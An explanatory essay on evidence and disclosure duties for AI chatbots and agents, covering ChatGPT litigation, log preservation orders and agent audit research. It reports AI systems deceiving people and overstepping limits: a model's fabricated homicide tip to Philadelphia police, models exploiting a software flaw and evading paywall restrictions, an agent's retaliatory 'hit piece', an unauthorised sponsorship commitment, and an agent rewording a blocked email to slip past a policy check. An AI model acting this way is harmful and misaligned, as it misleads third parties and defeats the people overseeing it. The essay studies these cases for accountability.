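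- OpenAI had not shown that the Stored Communications Act applies to ChatGPT.
- Its reference to British Columbia's privacy law was vague, and nobody from the province had claimed a privacy interest in more than a month.
- The RCMP had not asked for secrecy, and the provincial government opposed it.

She added that a blanket seal was "particularly inappropriate" when the press had already reported many of the conversations.

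The judge allowed narrow redactions of passages that could help someone carry out an attack. She refused the families' request to redact possible sexual content involving a minor. She wrote that ChatGPT's responses to a user who said she was a minor with mental health problems are a central issue in the case. She ordered the release of the logs on 8 December, without the dangerous passages, and gave the two sides 14 days to discuss how to file those passages under seal.

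#### The Stored Communications Act

The argument from the Stored Communications Act matters well beyond this case. Congress passed the Act in 1986, when email was new. It generally forbids companies that carry or store messages for the public to reveal their contents. The police can get them with a warrant, and the sender or the recipient can consent, but the Act makes no exception for an ordinary subpoena in a civil lawsuit. Colorado Lawyer's *From Prompt to Production* warns that it may therefore bar chatbot companies from answering one. If so, Adams's estate could get Soelberg's chats from OpenAI only with the consent of someone entitled to give it for him. (In 2017 the highest court of Massachusetts held that the representatives of a dead man's estate could consent on his behalf to the release of his emails.)

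Courts have not settled whether the Act covers chatbots. It regulates two kinds of provider, those that let people send messages and those that store or process data for them. Stanford CIS (2026), a research centre at Stanford's law school, found that the government's warrant application for ChatGPT records did not make clear which kind it considered OpenAI to be. Perkins Coie, a law firm, describes it as an open question whether the Fourth Amendment protects chatbot conversations from police searches.

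OpenAI has a fair point that people tell ChatGPT things they would otherwise put only in an email to a friend. But an email provider carries messages between other people, whereas OpenAI's own program writes half of the conversation. OpenAI could therefore count as the recipient, and a recipient may consent to disclosure. Judge Corley held only that OpenAI had not made its case, and other courts do not have to follow her.

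#### Whether the claims survive

A public chat log will not get the families suing over the Tumbler Ridge shooting a remedy if the judge decides that they have no claim. McIntyre (2026), in *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*, describes the company's motion to dismiss all 41 lawsuits. OpenAI argues that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots as it protects books and video games, and that it had no duty to warn the police. Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, relies on a California case that requires psychotherapists to protect people whom their patients threaten, and argues that ChatGPT played a similar role for some users. OpenAI answers that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. That is true, but Stacey's argument depends on the role ChatGPT played, not on a licence. If OpenAI wins this motion, the lawsuits will probably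 end before the families can get the rest of its internal records through the court.

OpenAI also wants the cases moved to British Columbia. It says that witnesses and records are there and that a court there could compel them more easily (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). The families reply that nearly everyone who helped review the account was in California, and that British Columbia's wrongful death law could leave some families with very little. The suits need records from both places. The records in California show what OpenAI knew and decided. Those in Canada would help show what the police would have done after a call, and without them nobody can establish that a warning would have prevented the shooting.

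### What else claimants need besides the chat

The other suits also depend on records that no user has seen. A chatbot's reply depends on the model version, hidden instructions that the company places ahead of the user's messages, and sometimes facts stored from earlier chats. An ordinary screenshot doesn't show any of these.

The Raines had Adam's chats and knew that he had used GPT-4o. Their complaint says that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content. They argue that the company could also have sent messages to a human reviewer, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. Flags matter because companies defend themselves by saying they did not know. In a suit over a shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT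 Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That would be much harder to argue if a system had flagged him, although a flag that no person read is weaker evidence of knowledge than a report that a manager rejected.

Internal tests show what the company knew about the product as a whole. Adams's estate alleges that OpenAI cut short the safety testing of the model her son used, and a published system card may provide some evidence for such a claim. In October 2025 the Raines added an allegation that OpenAI had loosened ChatGPT's rules on conversations about suicide before Adam died. They could make this allegation because OpenAI had published versions of those rules. The company's internal messages would show who approved the changes and what that person had read first.

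The states that have sued OpenAI, starting with Florida, mostly challenge its public claims about safety, so they need these company-wide records more than individual users' chats. States can also demand documents before they sue, though California says it got little that way. In its separate criminal investigation of the university shooting, Florida can use search warrants to get conversations. Victims can't get search warrants, but they may benefit later if prosecutors use the chats at a public trial.

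Few of these cases have ended. In January 2026, Google and Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, agreed to settle suits by several families on secret terms. One of the families was that of a 14-year-old Florida boy who had died by suicide. His mother had won a ruling in May 2025, when a federal judge declined, at that early stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. No court seems to have ordered OpenAI to compensate anyone over a conversation, and none of the state suits seems to have reached a judgment.

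### Deleted chats and the copyright case

The main ruling on whether a chatbot company may delete evidence came from a copyright dispute in which *The New York Times* and other publishers accuse OpenAI of copying their articles to train its models. The publishers wanted to examine ChatGPT's replies to see how often it reproduces their work, and in January 2025 they told the court that OpenAI was deleting some of those replies.

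On 13 May 2025, in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, Magistrate Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve the output logs that it would otherwise delete (Wang, 2025). Days later she refused to narrow the order, according to the law firm Duane Morris in *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights* (2025). *NYT to start searching deleted ChatGPT logs after beating OpenAI in court* (Belanger, 2025) reports that the order covered chats that users had deleted and "temporary" chats that they had expected to vanish. OpenAI complained that it had to abandon long-standing privacy norms, and the district judge, Sidney Stein, rejected its objections. After late September 2025, OpenAI no longer had to save newly deleted chats, but it still had to keep what it had already saved.

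The order, issued in a newspaper's copyright lawsuit, may have helped people who had no part in that case. If Soelberg deleted any chats between 13 May and his death on 5 August, OpenAI should still have had them. Adam Raine died in April, before the order, so any chats he had deleted would probably have been gone.

The publishers then asked for a sample of the logs, and the court ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations without users' names. Judge Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026. The National Law Review reports that OpenAI keeps tens of billions of logs, so the sample is at most about 0.1 percent of them.

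#### The case for privacy

*Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats*, a critical commentary, stresses that the users whose chats are in that sample have no stake in the case and no chance to object. Removing names protects them imperfectly, because a person who describes her job, town and illness may have identified herself. In its brief, OpenAI (2025) called the order "one of the largest transfers of private personal information ever ordered" by a federal trial court. It compared the demand to making Google hand over millions of irrelevant Gmail messages, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*.

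One user tried to challenge the preservation order as a "nationwide mass surveillance program", and Judge Wang answered that courts are not law enforcement agencies. But *Judge denies creating “mass surveillance program” harming all ChatGPT users* quotes a lawyer's warning that police and private litigants will soon ask for people's chats for all sorts of purposes. Private litigants have already asked for chats in the Tumbler Ridge suits.

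#### The claimants' case

The strongest argument for the claimants is that a company should not be able to destroy the evidence against it by following its normal routine. Ars Technica reports that, according to the publishers, OpenAI would not share even basic information about its deletion practices, and Microsoft had preserved the logs of its own chatbot, Copilot. A protective order also binds the lawyers who see the chats. Judge Stein pointed out that ChatGPT's users, unlike people whose phones were tapped, "voluntarily submitted their communications" to OpenAI, according to the National Law Review.

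That last point is weaker than it sounds, because someone who chooses to tell a company something has not chosen to tell a newspaper's lawyers. OpenAI's claim to protect privacy is also open to challenge. In a proposed class action, two users allege that outside contractors already read millions of conversations without users' consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*.

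Injured people should not have to win this argument. The publishers need chats from many users to measure how often ChatGPT copies their articles. Adams's estate needs only his chats, identified as his, so a sample without names would be useless to it. A legal hold on his account would not affect other users, though it would come too late to preserve any chat he had already deleted.

### What a provider would have to keep and release

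One possible set of duties would treat the three claimants differently:

| Record | How long the provider keeps it | The user | A dead user's family | A person the user hurt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole conversation, with times | Until the user deletes it, or longer after a complaint or a staff review for danger | On request | On the executor's request, unless the user forbade it | By court order, relevant parts only |
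| The model version, hidden instructions and stored facts behind each reply | As long as the conversation | On request | On the executor's request | By court order |
| Safety flags, and what staff did about them | Until the deadline for suing | After an injury | After a death | By court order |
| A working copy of the model, its test results and the decisions to change its safeguards | Until the deadline for suing over its last use | By court order | By court order | By court order |

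Third parties should have to go to a judge because the company cannot tell an honest request from a malicious one. The woman whose former partner harassed her has good reason to want his chats, but he could also claim that she had hurt him and ask for hers. This rule only helps third parties who already suspect that a chatbot was involved. Adams's family had some of Soelberg's chats only because they were public. If the company's staff judged that a user was a threat to someone who was later harmed, the company could reasonably be required to tell the victim or the family that a record exists.

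The provider will object that releasing flags could teach users how to avoid them, but releasing them only after an injury mostly addresses this. Keeping chats longer is more troubling. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15 percent of its weekly users, over a million people, have conversations that show possible suicidal planning or intent. Keeping every such chat for the two years that Californians usually have to sue over an injury would create a store of chats from people's worst moments. The table therefore requires longer retention only when staff have reviewed a conversation, not whenever software flags one. Under that rule OpenAI would have had to keep Van Rootselaar's first account, but it could still delete a conversation that software flagged and no human read.

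### A swollen calf

Suppose Paul, who is 58, gets off a long flight on a Monday with a swollen, painful calf. He describes this to a chatbot, which tells him he has probably strained a muscle and should rest for a week. On Friday a blood clot travels from his leg to his lung. He survives, but he misses four months of work.

The conversation record is enough to prove what advice the chatbot gave. It shows that the user mentioned the flight and the swelling, which together should make anyone think of a clot, and that the reply did not mention one. If he had left out the flight, the record would help the company.

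Knowing the model version lets an expert test whether the advice was a fluke. She sends Paul's messages to the same version, with the same hidden instructions, 200 times. If 70 replies tell him to wait, the program gives this advice 35 percent of the time. If a later version does so in only 4 replies, or 2 percent, the company was evidently able to build a safer one. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, so the people suing over that model depend on the company for access to run such a test.

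The safety flags would probably add nothing, because a question about a sore leg resembles neither violence nor self-harm. The internal tests could matter much more, because if the company had measured how often the model misses clots, Paul could show that it knew about the problem. If the company had removed an instruction to send people with such symptoms to a doctor, he could ask why. He would need a court order for both, so he would have to file a plausible complaint first, and the conversation should be enough for that.

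#### From the advice to the injury

None of these records shows that the advice caused the clot to reach his lung. Paul has to prove that with better advice he would have seen a doctor in time, and that treatment would then have prevented the embolism. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that he would have seen a doctor in time and, if he had, an 80 percent chance that treatment would have prevented the embolism. The chance that better advice would have spared him is then 48 percent (0.6 × 0.8), slightly less likely than not. But a jury that considered each question separately would find both more likely than not, and might well decide for him.

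The conversation can help answer the first question. If Paul asked "should I get this looked at today?", he was evidently ready to go, and the reply discouraged him. If he wrote that he never goes to doctors, he would be much less likely to win. The second question depends on hospital records and a medical expert. In Europe, the new presumptions about defective products could reduce what he has to prove.

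Suicide is much harder to trace to a cause than a blood clot. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that OpenAI says Adam Raine's full chat history shows ChatGPT did not cause his death. According to the company, the program directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and he told it he had had suicidal thoughts for years before using it. His parents say the same history shows months of encouragement. Both descriptions could be accurate, since a program that gives the right answer 100 times can still do great harm with its other answers. To decide what would have happened without ChatGPT, a jury would have to hear from people who knew Adam and from doctors who can say how much each kind of reply was likely to influence a troubled 16-year-old.

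## What AI agents would have to disclose

A person harmed by a chatbot's advice usually has a record of the conversation, but an AI agent can harm people who have never used it, because it takes actions such as sending messages or buying things with little supervision of each step. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) describes a software maintainer who reported in February 2026 that an agent had published a "hit piece" after the maintainer's project rejected its code. The agent's operator had reportedly given it broad freedom to blog and did not read the post before it was published.

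Several firms can also be involved in a single action. When an agent sends an email, one company may have made the model, another may have built the agent around it, a third may deliver the email, and a fourth may run the website that the agent relied on. Each has part of the record, but the agent's own log is often the only account of why it acted.

### One errand, two people harmed

In this invented case, Tom is getting married on 12 June. He uses a personal agent with access to his email and credit card. On 3 February he types, "Find a cheaper caterer, up to $4,000, and sort it out with the venue."

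The agent checks a public register of hygiene inspections and mistakes Tom's current caterer, Rosa's Table, for a café called Rosa's that failed one. It emails the venue from Tom's account, saying he is dropping Rosa's Table because of the failed inspection. Then it books another caterer for 12 July, a month after the wedding, and pays a $600 deposit.

The venue stops recommending Rosa to couples. Over the next four months, she loses eight bookings and $4,000 in profit before someone at the venue tells her why.

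| Who | What they know on 3 February |
|---|---|
| Tom | His own instruction, and the agent's summary: "New caterer booked, venue informed" |
| The company that sells the agent | The instruction, the pages the agent read, the email and the payment |
| The company that made the model | The text that passed through the model, perhaps without Tom's name |
| The email provider | The sender, recipient, time and text |
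| The card company | The amount, the payee and the time, but not the wedding date |
| The new caterer | A booking for 12 July |
| The venue | An email that appears to come from Tom |
| Rosa | Nothing |

Tom will probably catch the wrong date when the new caterer writes to him. The false accusation is in his sent mail, but he has no reason to look there. In June, Rosa will see an email signed by Tom and conclude that he lied about her. He can truthfully reply that he never wrote it, but she may not believe him.

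Only the agent company's log shows that the agent read the wrong entry in the register. If the company deletes logs after 30 days, it deleted that evidence in early March. Rosa can still prove what the venue received, because the email is in two mailboxes and the card company has a record of the payment, but she can't prove how the mistake happened.

### The Philadelphia tip

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved homicide through a form on a Philadelphia police page. The tip took almost twelve weeks to come to the police's attention. Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The tip read in part, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area", although the page contained no description. Anthropic had instructed the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal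 data, buy things or submit anything destructive. But "the instructions did not rule out form submissions", as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes from the company's report.

The tip entered police records, but the email alert went to spam and nobody investigated. Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that the company told the police on 7 October. Anthropic published its report two days later. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Associated Press' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes them as saying such cases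 "involve real victims, grieving families".

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) also describes models that exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server and got around restrictions to reach data that required a fee. Anthropic says these cases had minimal real-world impact and that it notified each government agency involved. It has switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it is confident that its monitoring catches such behaviour.

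The police had the text of the tip for 81 days, but a reader could not have known from the quoted wording that a program had produced it. If the alert had reached detectives, they might have spent days looking for a person who did not exist, or questioned a real one. Anthropic was unusually well placed to find the mistake because it had made the model, run the agent and kept the transcript. In Tom's case, three companies would have had to combine their records.

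### Should companies have to tell third parties?

The case for a duty to notify is that the recipient cannot correct something it does not know is false. If the agent company had emailed the venue in February, Rosa could have been back on its list within days. The EU and California already require some companies to report serious incidents, and Slashdot's *Claude Sent Police a Fake Murder Tip* (2026) describes a White House requirement to report security incidents. But reporting to a government does not by itself inform the person who needs to know.

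In Philadelphia, though, a duty to notify would have shortened only the last nine of the 81 days, because before then Anthropic did not know there was anything to report. A notification rule therefore does little unless the company also has to look for mistakes.

Finding an AI agent's mistakes is hard, and a badly written duty to disclose could discourage companies from looking, as with bias tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 test transcripts for cases in which its models had broken into outside systems. The search found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged, and found no other incidents as serious. To avoid rewarding companies that never look, the disclosure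 deadline could start on the day a reasonable search would have found the mistake, whether or not the company searched.

Too many notices would also be a problem. If 10 million people each had an agent send five messages a day, and one message in a thousand contained a mistake, companies would have to send 50,000 notices a day. Most would be about trivial errors, and recipients would soon ignore them. European data protection law handles a similar problem by requiring companies to tell people about a data breach only if it is likely to put them at high risk. A rule for agents could require notice only for false statements and unauthorised acts that could harm someone's finances, liberty or reputation.

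Anthropic said it did not name most of the affected organisations because doing so could expose weaknesses in their systems and because they had asked it not to. Those are good reasons to keep a name out of a public report, but not to avoid telling the organisation itself. If a message accuses someone, that person should also receive the notice. Otherwise the venue would learn of the mistake and Rosa would still depend on it to tell her.

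### Identifying the agent

Rosa's first problem is that the email looks as if Tom wrote it. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes agent identifiers, which would let others know that they are dealing with an agent and which one. The venue's copy of the email might carry a signed label with the agent company's name, a number for this agent and an address for complaints. The company would keep a record linking the number to Tom and release his name only for good cause, much as a vehicle registry does with number plates.

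Engineers are already drafting the technical parts. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) discusses a September 2026 draft from a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards. Under the draft, an agent has its own identity, and a separate authorisation server issues each permission. The draft is unfinished and creates no legal duty. The minimum it requires logs to record includes the action the agent requested but not details such as an email's recipient, so a log could comply without showing that the email went to the venue.

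A label would have let Rosa write to the agent company and ask it to keep the log, though she would first have had to see the email, which took four months. It would not have shown the venue that the accusation was false. In Philadelphia, a label would have let the police trace the tip to Anthropic, but only if somebody had taken the tip out of the spam folder.

Identifiers are also easy to avoid. An agent that works through Tom's own browser and mailbox looks like Tom to everyone else, and a fraudster will leave the label off. Identifiers would mostly help people harmed by mistakes of lawful products, such as Rosa and the Philadelphia police, rather than scam victims.

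### What the user authorised

Payment companies have a strong interest in proving that a customer agreed to a purchase. In September 2025 Google announced a protocol for agent payments that uses signed records called mandates. One records the user's instructions, such as a price limit, for purchases the agent will make alone. Another records the exact basket and price when the user is there to approve the purchase. A third shows the card network and the bank that an agent was involved.

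Suppose Tom had signed an instruction for a caterer on 12 June. Comparing it with the order and the booking would show where the date went wrong:

| Tom's signed instruction | The agent's order | The caterer's booking | Whose mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June | 12 July | 12 July | The agent's |
| 12 June | 12 June | 12 July | The caterer's |
| 12 July | 12 July | 12 July | Tom's |

Without the signed instruction, the bank and the caterer have only the order and the booking, so they cannot tell the cases in the first and third rows apart.

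Which system records an approval matters as much as what the record contains. In an example Zhao invents, a firm says that a person approves every email its agent sends outside the firm. The agent's chat window recorded that a user clicked to confirm one email, but the authorisation server, which issues the actual permissions, had no approval covering it. The email violated the firm's own policy because the only record of confirmation came from the agent's own interface. Even a genuine approval shows only that somebody signed in and agreed, not what they understood.

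Signed instructions work better for purchases than for messages, because a computer can check whether a date or a price is correct. If Tom had signed a permission to email the venue about the change of caterer, it would have covered the false accusation too. To prevent that, he would have had to approve the text of the email.

### What an incident report would contain

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* sorts the causes of AI agents' failures into three groups. System factors come from how a company built the agent, such as the lack of a check on accusations before the agent sends them. Contextual factors come from the task and its surroundings, such as a register that lists two businesses with similar names. Cognitive errors are visible mistakes in handling information, such as treating those two businesses as one. The term "cognitive" does not imply that the agent thinks like a person. The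 paper proposes a short report for each incident and more detailed records that companies would keep for investigators.

| Subject | In the report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent did | A redacted log, or its harmless parts | Everything that went into and came out of the model and the software around it, with times and anonymised user numbers |
| The system | The exact model and system version, settings and public documents | Records of training, tests and changes, and secure access to the same version for a re-run |
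| The tools it used | Each tool's name, version and powers, and what it requires for access | What the agent did or tried to do, what came back, how it got access, and the tool's state before and after, such as the contents of a shopping cart |

The last row would help Tom most, since a record of the booking form before and after the agent used it would show when June was changed to July. The log matters more for Rosa because it would include the register entry and any reasoning text the model produced before the email. That text is useful but not conclusive because, according to the paper, a model's written reasoning does not always match the process that produced its action.

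The paper recommends keeping full logs for a default period and extending that period when an investigation starts. For riskier uses, such as agents that can buy things, it recommends a longer period from the start. It reports that in 2025 Anthropic kept business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, or for up to two years when it detected violations of its usage rules. If Anthropic had deleted its test logs after 30 days, it could not have found the Philadelphia tip on day 72. Anthropic has agreed to store nothing for some business customers, which might leave an investigator with little to examine.

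The report is meant for investigators, and the paper proposes no right for the harmed person to see it. A short message, like the one English hospitals must send injured patients, would tell Rosa enough if it included the email's text and the source of the mistake.

### Five conditions for an audit

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, ask what has to be true of an agent's records before anyone can reach a defensible verdict on what it did. They list five conditions and argue that a verdict needs all of them:

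| Condition | The question it answers | What could go wrong in Tom's case |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | The log shows "email sent" without the text |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | The log omits a first draft that a filter blocked |
| Policy checkability | Did it follow the rules? | No field shows whether Tom approved the email |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | The log names the email tool but not the program that wrote the message |
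| Evidence integrity | Can anyone trust the record? | Staff could edit the log without trace |

Lifecycle coverage is the least familiar. Nian and colleagues describe a case in which a policy check blocks an agent's email. The agent changes the text and tries again, and a human approves the second version. An auditor who sees only the final email cannot tell whether the agent followed the policy or evaded it. A record of the blocked draft could matter a great deal to a claimant, because it would show that the company had a warning.

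Responsibility is harder to assign when AI agents delegate to one another. If one agent passes a job to a second, which uses another company's add-on to call a website, the log may show only that call. Nian and colleagues want the log to show the whole chain, from the user to the outside service.

Policy checkability resembles Janssen's test of whether a log can be used to answer a legal question. If a company requires users to approve any message that criticises a named business, but the log has no field for approval, Nian and colleagues call the rule undecidable from that log, which does not mean the agent broke it.

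### When the evidence is missing

Zhao extends the idea from single actions to a company's public promises, such as "a person approves every external email". Before anyone can check such a claim, somebody must specify the policy, the actions and dates it covers, the records needed to check it, who writes those records, and the rule for deciding. The records then support the claim, contradict it or leave it undecidable.

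In the invented firm, staff lost one hour of the server's log when they moved data to a new system. An email from that hour has no surviving record of approval, but reporting a violation would be a mistake, because the approval may have existed. On another occasion, the firm's mail gateway, which handles every outgoing email, recorded four emails with attachments from the agent's account, while the agent's signed log recorded three. The agent might have sent the fourth without logging it, the log might have lost the entry, or a person might have used the same account.

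A claim of this kind is therefore much easier to disprove than to prove. If the approval log is complete, one email without an approval contradicts the claim. To support it, the company needs a record that would have included every email, and the agent's own log can't serve as that record, however well the company protects it from editing. Zhao's main practical advice is to route important actions through a component that the agent does not control and have it keep a second record.

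This favours claimants who have one clear case, but they may not be able to get the approval log. If the company behind Tom's agent advertised that users approve every message, Tom could say he never approved the one about Rosa. The company's complete log of approvals would show whether he did. If the company has lost that log, Zhao's method gives no answer, but a court still has to decide.

### What anyone has tested

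Tests so far show that better records are technically feasible, but not that they have helped anyone get a remedy. Nian and colleagues made 617 security findings in six prominent open-source projects, which suggests that many agent systems lack the basic protections that trustworthy records need. In a separate test, checking each action before it ran and writing a tamper-evident record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds. They also found that investigators could recover only part of the information about responsibility when ordinary logs were missing.

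Zhao's method for checking claims is untested, and no agent ran in the worked case. A preprint that Zhao cites gives some support for keeping a second record. In that study, researchers planted 28 omissions and fabrications in agents' records. A log kept outside the agent's own software revealed all 28, while a chain of linked codes over the log kept by that software revealed none.

Zhao also warns that test scores can mislead. A tool from the same group checks whether agents have more access than their tasks require. On 1,187 sample configurations, the tool's combined rules had an F1 score of 0.654, while a rule that flagged every configuration scored 0.601. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed cases and false alarms. A vendor that advertised only the 0.654 would make its checker look much better than it is.

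Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, have gone furthest towards calculating responsibility. Each program in a group signs its messages and cites the messages it acted on. The system then works out which messages would have had to be different to prevent the harm, and re-runs events to check. It grades responsibility as

ρ = 1 / (|*X*| + |*W*|)

where *X* is the smallest set of messages that would have to change and *W* is any other messages that the calculation must hold fixed. If two of Tom's programs had each sent the venue the false accusation, and either email would have been enough, both would have to change and each would score 1/2. If one program had misread the register and another had passed the mistake on, stopping either would have prevented the harm, so each would score 1. The grades are therefore not shares of the damages. Du and Chen also check whether a program broke a duty, so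 one that faithfully passed on a mistake need not be at fault.

In tests on groups of language models solving school maths problems, the system cut errors in assigning responsibility to about a third of the standard method's. In scenarios based on robot accidents, it recovered the responsibility planted in them and blamed nobody for genuine accidents. Those are strong results compared with earlier methods, the best of which named the right agent 53.5 percent of the time and the right step 14.2 percent. But the system relies on exact re-runs, which require software that behaves identically each time, and commercial models often do not. All influence between the programs also has to pass through the recorded channel, so a phone call between two employees would not appear in the record.

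For identifiers and signed payment instructions, there seems to be no published study of whether they have got anyone's money back.

### Who pays

An agent cannot pay damages, so a court has to decide which of the people and companies involved should pay. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected Air Canada's suggestion that its website chatbot was responsible for its own actions. It made the airline compensate a passenger who had kept a screenshot of the chatbot's incorrect information about bereavement fares. Yao notes that a California law, AB 316, now prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from relying on its autonomy as a complete defence.

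To divide responsibility between user and company, Yao proposes four questions that a court could answer from the log. Applied to the email about Rosa, they would go like this:

- Did a person set a goal? Yes, Tom wanted a new caterer.
- Do the logged steps connect that goal to the harmful act? Yes, telling the venue about the change is an ordinary part of the job.
- Was the act within the permissions given? Yes, Tom had let the agent use his email.
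- Was it high-risk, for example because it affected a third party or had legal consequences, and did the agent go ahead without asking? Yes.

Yao would treat Tom like a customer who hires an independent contractor. Tom chose the result but not the method, so he would not automatically be liable for the method. The company that let the agent send accusations without asking him could be responsible. If the agent had gone on to post bad reviews of Rosa on five websites, no step would connect the reviews to the wedding. Yao would then free Tom of liability and hold the developer strictly liable for a defective design, with no need to prove negligence.

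The same reasoning applies to a purchase that the *New York Times* reported in March 2026. Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He said he could not pay, and eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend. Yao argues that a request for meetings should not authorise a five-figure commitment, and that a company that set no spending cap or confirmation step may be liable. Heyneman would bear more of the liability if he had knowingly given the agent general authority to sign contracts.

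Yao's scheme is a sensible way to divide blame between a user and a company, but it would help Rosa less. American strict product liability generally covers injuries and damaged property, not lost bookings, and the EU's new product rules also exclude purely financial loss. She would do better to claim defamation or negligence. The scheme also relies on the agent's own log, and that log, including the intermediate goals it recorded, may not reflect what produced the email.

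When the log is missing, Yao would let the court draw an inference against whoever controlled the logging, or make that party disprove the claim. This lets courts decide cases that Zhao's method leaves undecidable. The agent company chose how long to keep the log and Rosa had no say, so it is fair for the company to bear the risk. The rule should be milder if a company lost records despite reasonable care, but the company should still face some consequence.

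#### Payment disputes

Tom's $600 might be easier to recover, because payment law already puts much of the burden of proof on banks. In the United States, a credit card customer is liable for at most $50 of unauthorised use, and the card issuer has to prove that a disputed use was authorised. Under European law, a record of the card's use is not necessarily enough to prove that the customer agreed to the payment.

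These rules suit payments made with stolen cards better than payments an agent makes by mistake. Tom gave the agent his card and permission to spend, so the bank will probably say that he authorised the payment. The law is unsettled on how far an agent's authority extends when it departs from its instructions. A signed instruction for 12 June would strengthen his case considerably.

Even if Tom wins the dispute, the card system can only move the loss between him, the bank and the new caterer, and none of them made the mistake. The agent company is not a party to the dispute, so Tom would need a separate claim against it, and its terms of service may limit what he can recover. A payment scheme for agents could fix this by requiring the agent company to pay for any order that doesn't match the signed instruction.

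### Privacy, cost and small developers

An agent's log can reveal more private information than a chat history. To find the venue's address, Tom's agent might read fifty emails, including some from relatives who never agreed to this, and a complete log would contain them all. Keeping a second record with another company creates a second place from which the information can leak. Zhao proposes limiting that record to the fields needed to decide the claim. For the email to the venue, these might be the sender, the recipient, the time and a code like those in tamper-evident logs, which could be used to verify the venue's copy without revealing the text.

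Identifiers create a different privacy risk. If Tom's agent used the same number on every website, the sites could combine their records and build a profile of him. Using a new number for each site would prevent most of this, but the agent company would still need to be able to trace every number to his account.

Logging adds little delay. At the 8.3 milliseconds per action that Nian and colleagues measured, an agent that took 200 actions to plan a wedding would lose about 1.7 seconds. The larger expenses are storage, secure access for investigators and working copies of old model versions. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* acknowledges that companies keep logs only briefly, partly because of such expenses. Companies are also unsure what liability they take on by documenting an incident, which discourages them from reporting it.

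The most serious objection to these requirements is the burden on small developers. A large company can run an authorisation server and negotiate with card networks, but a student who publishes an agent for free cannot. If websites accepted only agents with recognised identifiers, a few big firms could decide which agents may use the web. Developers who give software away also have no logs, because it runs on other people's computers, so it would be unfair to draw an inference against them for lacking the logs.

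It would help to put the duty on whoever runs the agent, as Yao's rule does by basing it on who controls the logging. Small developers can also rely on records that other companies already keep. A mail provider logs what it sends and a bank logs what it pays, so an agent that uses them for every message and payment leaves a second record at almost no extra cost. The duties could also depend on what an agent can do rather than on how large its developer is. A program that only sorts Tom's photographs would need none of this, while one that can spend his money or write to strangers in his name would need an identifier and a log kept for as long as the time limit for suing.
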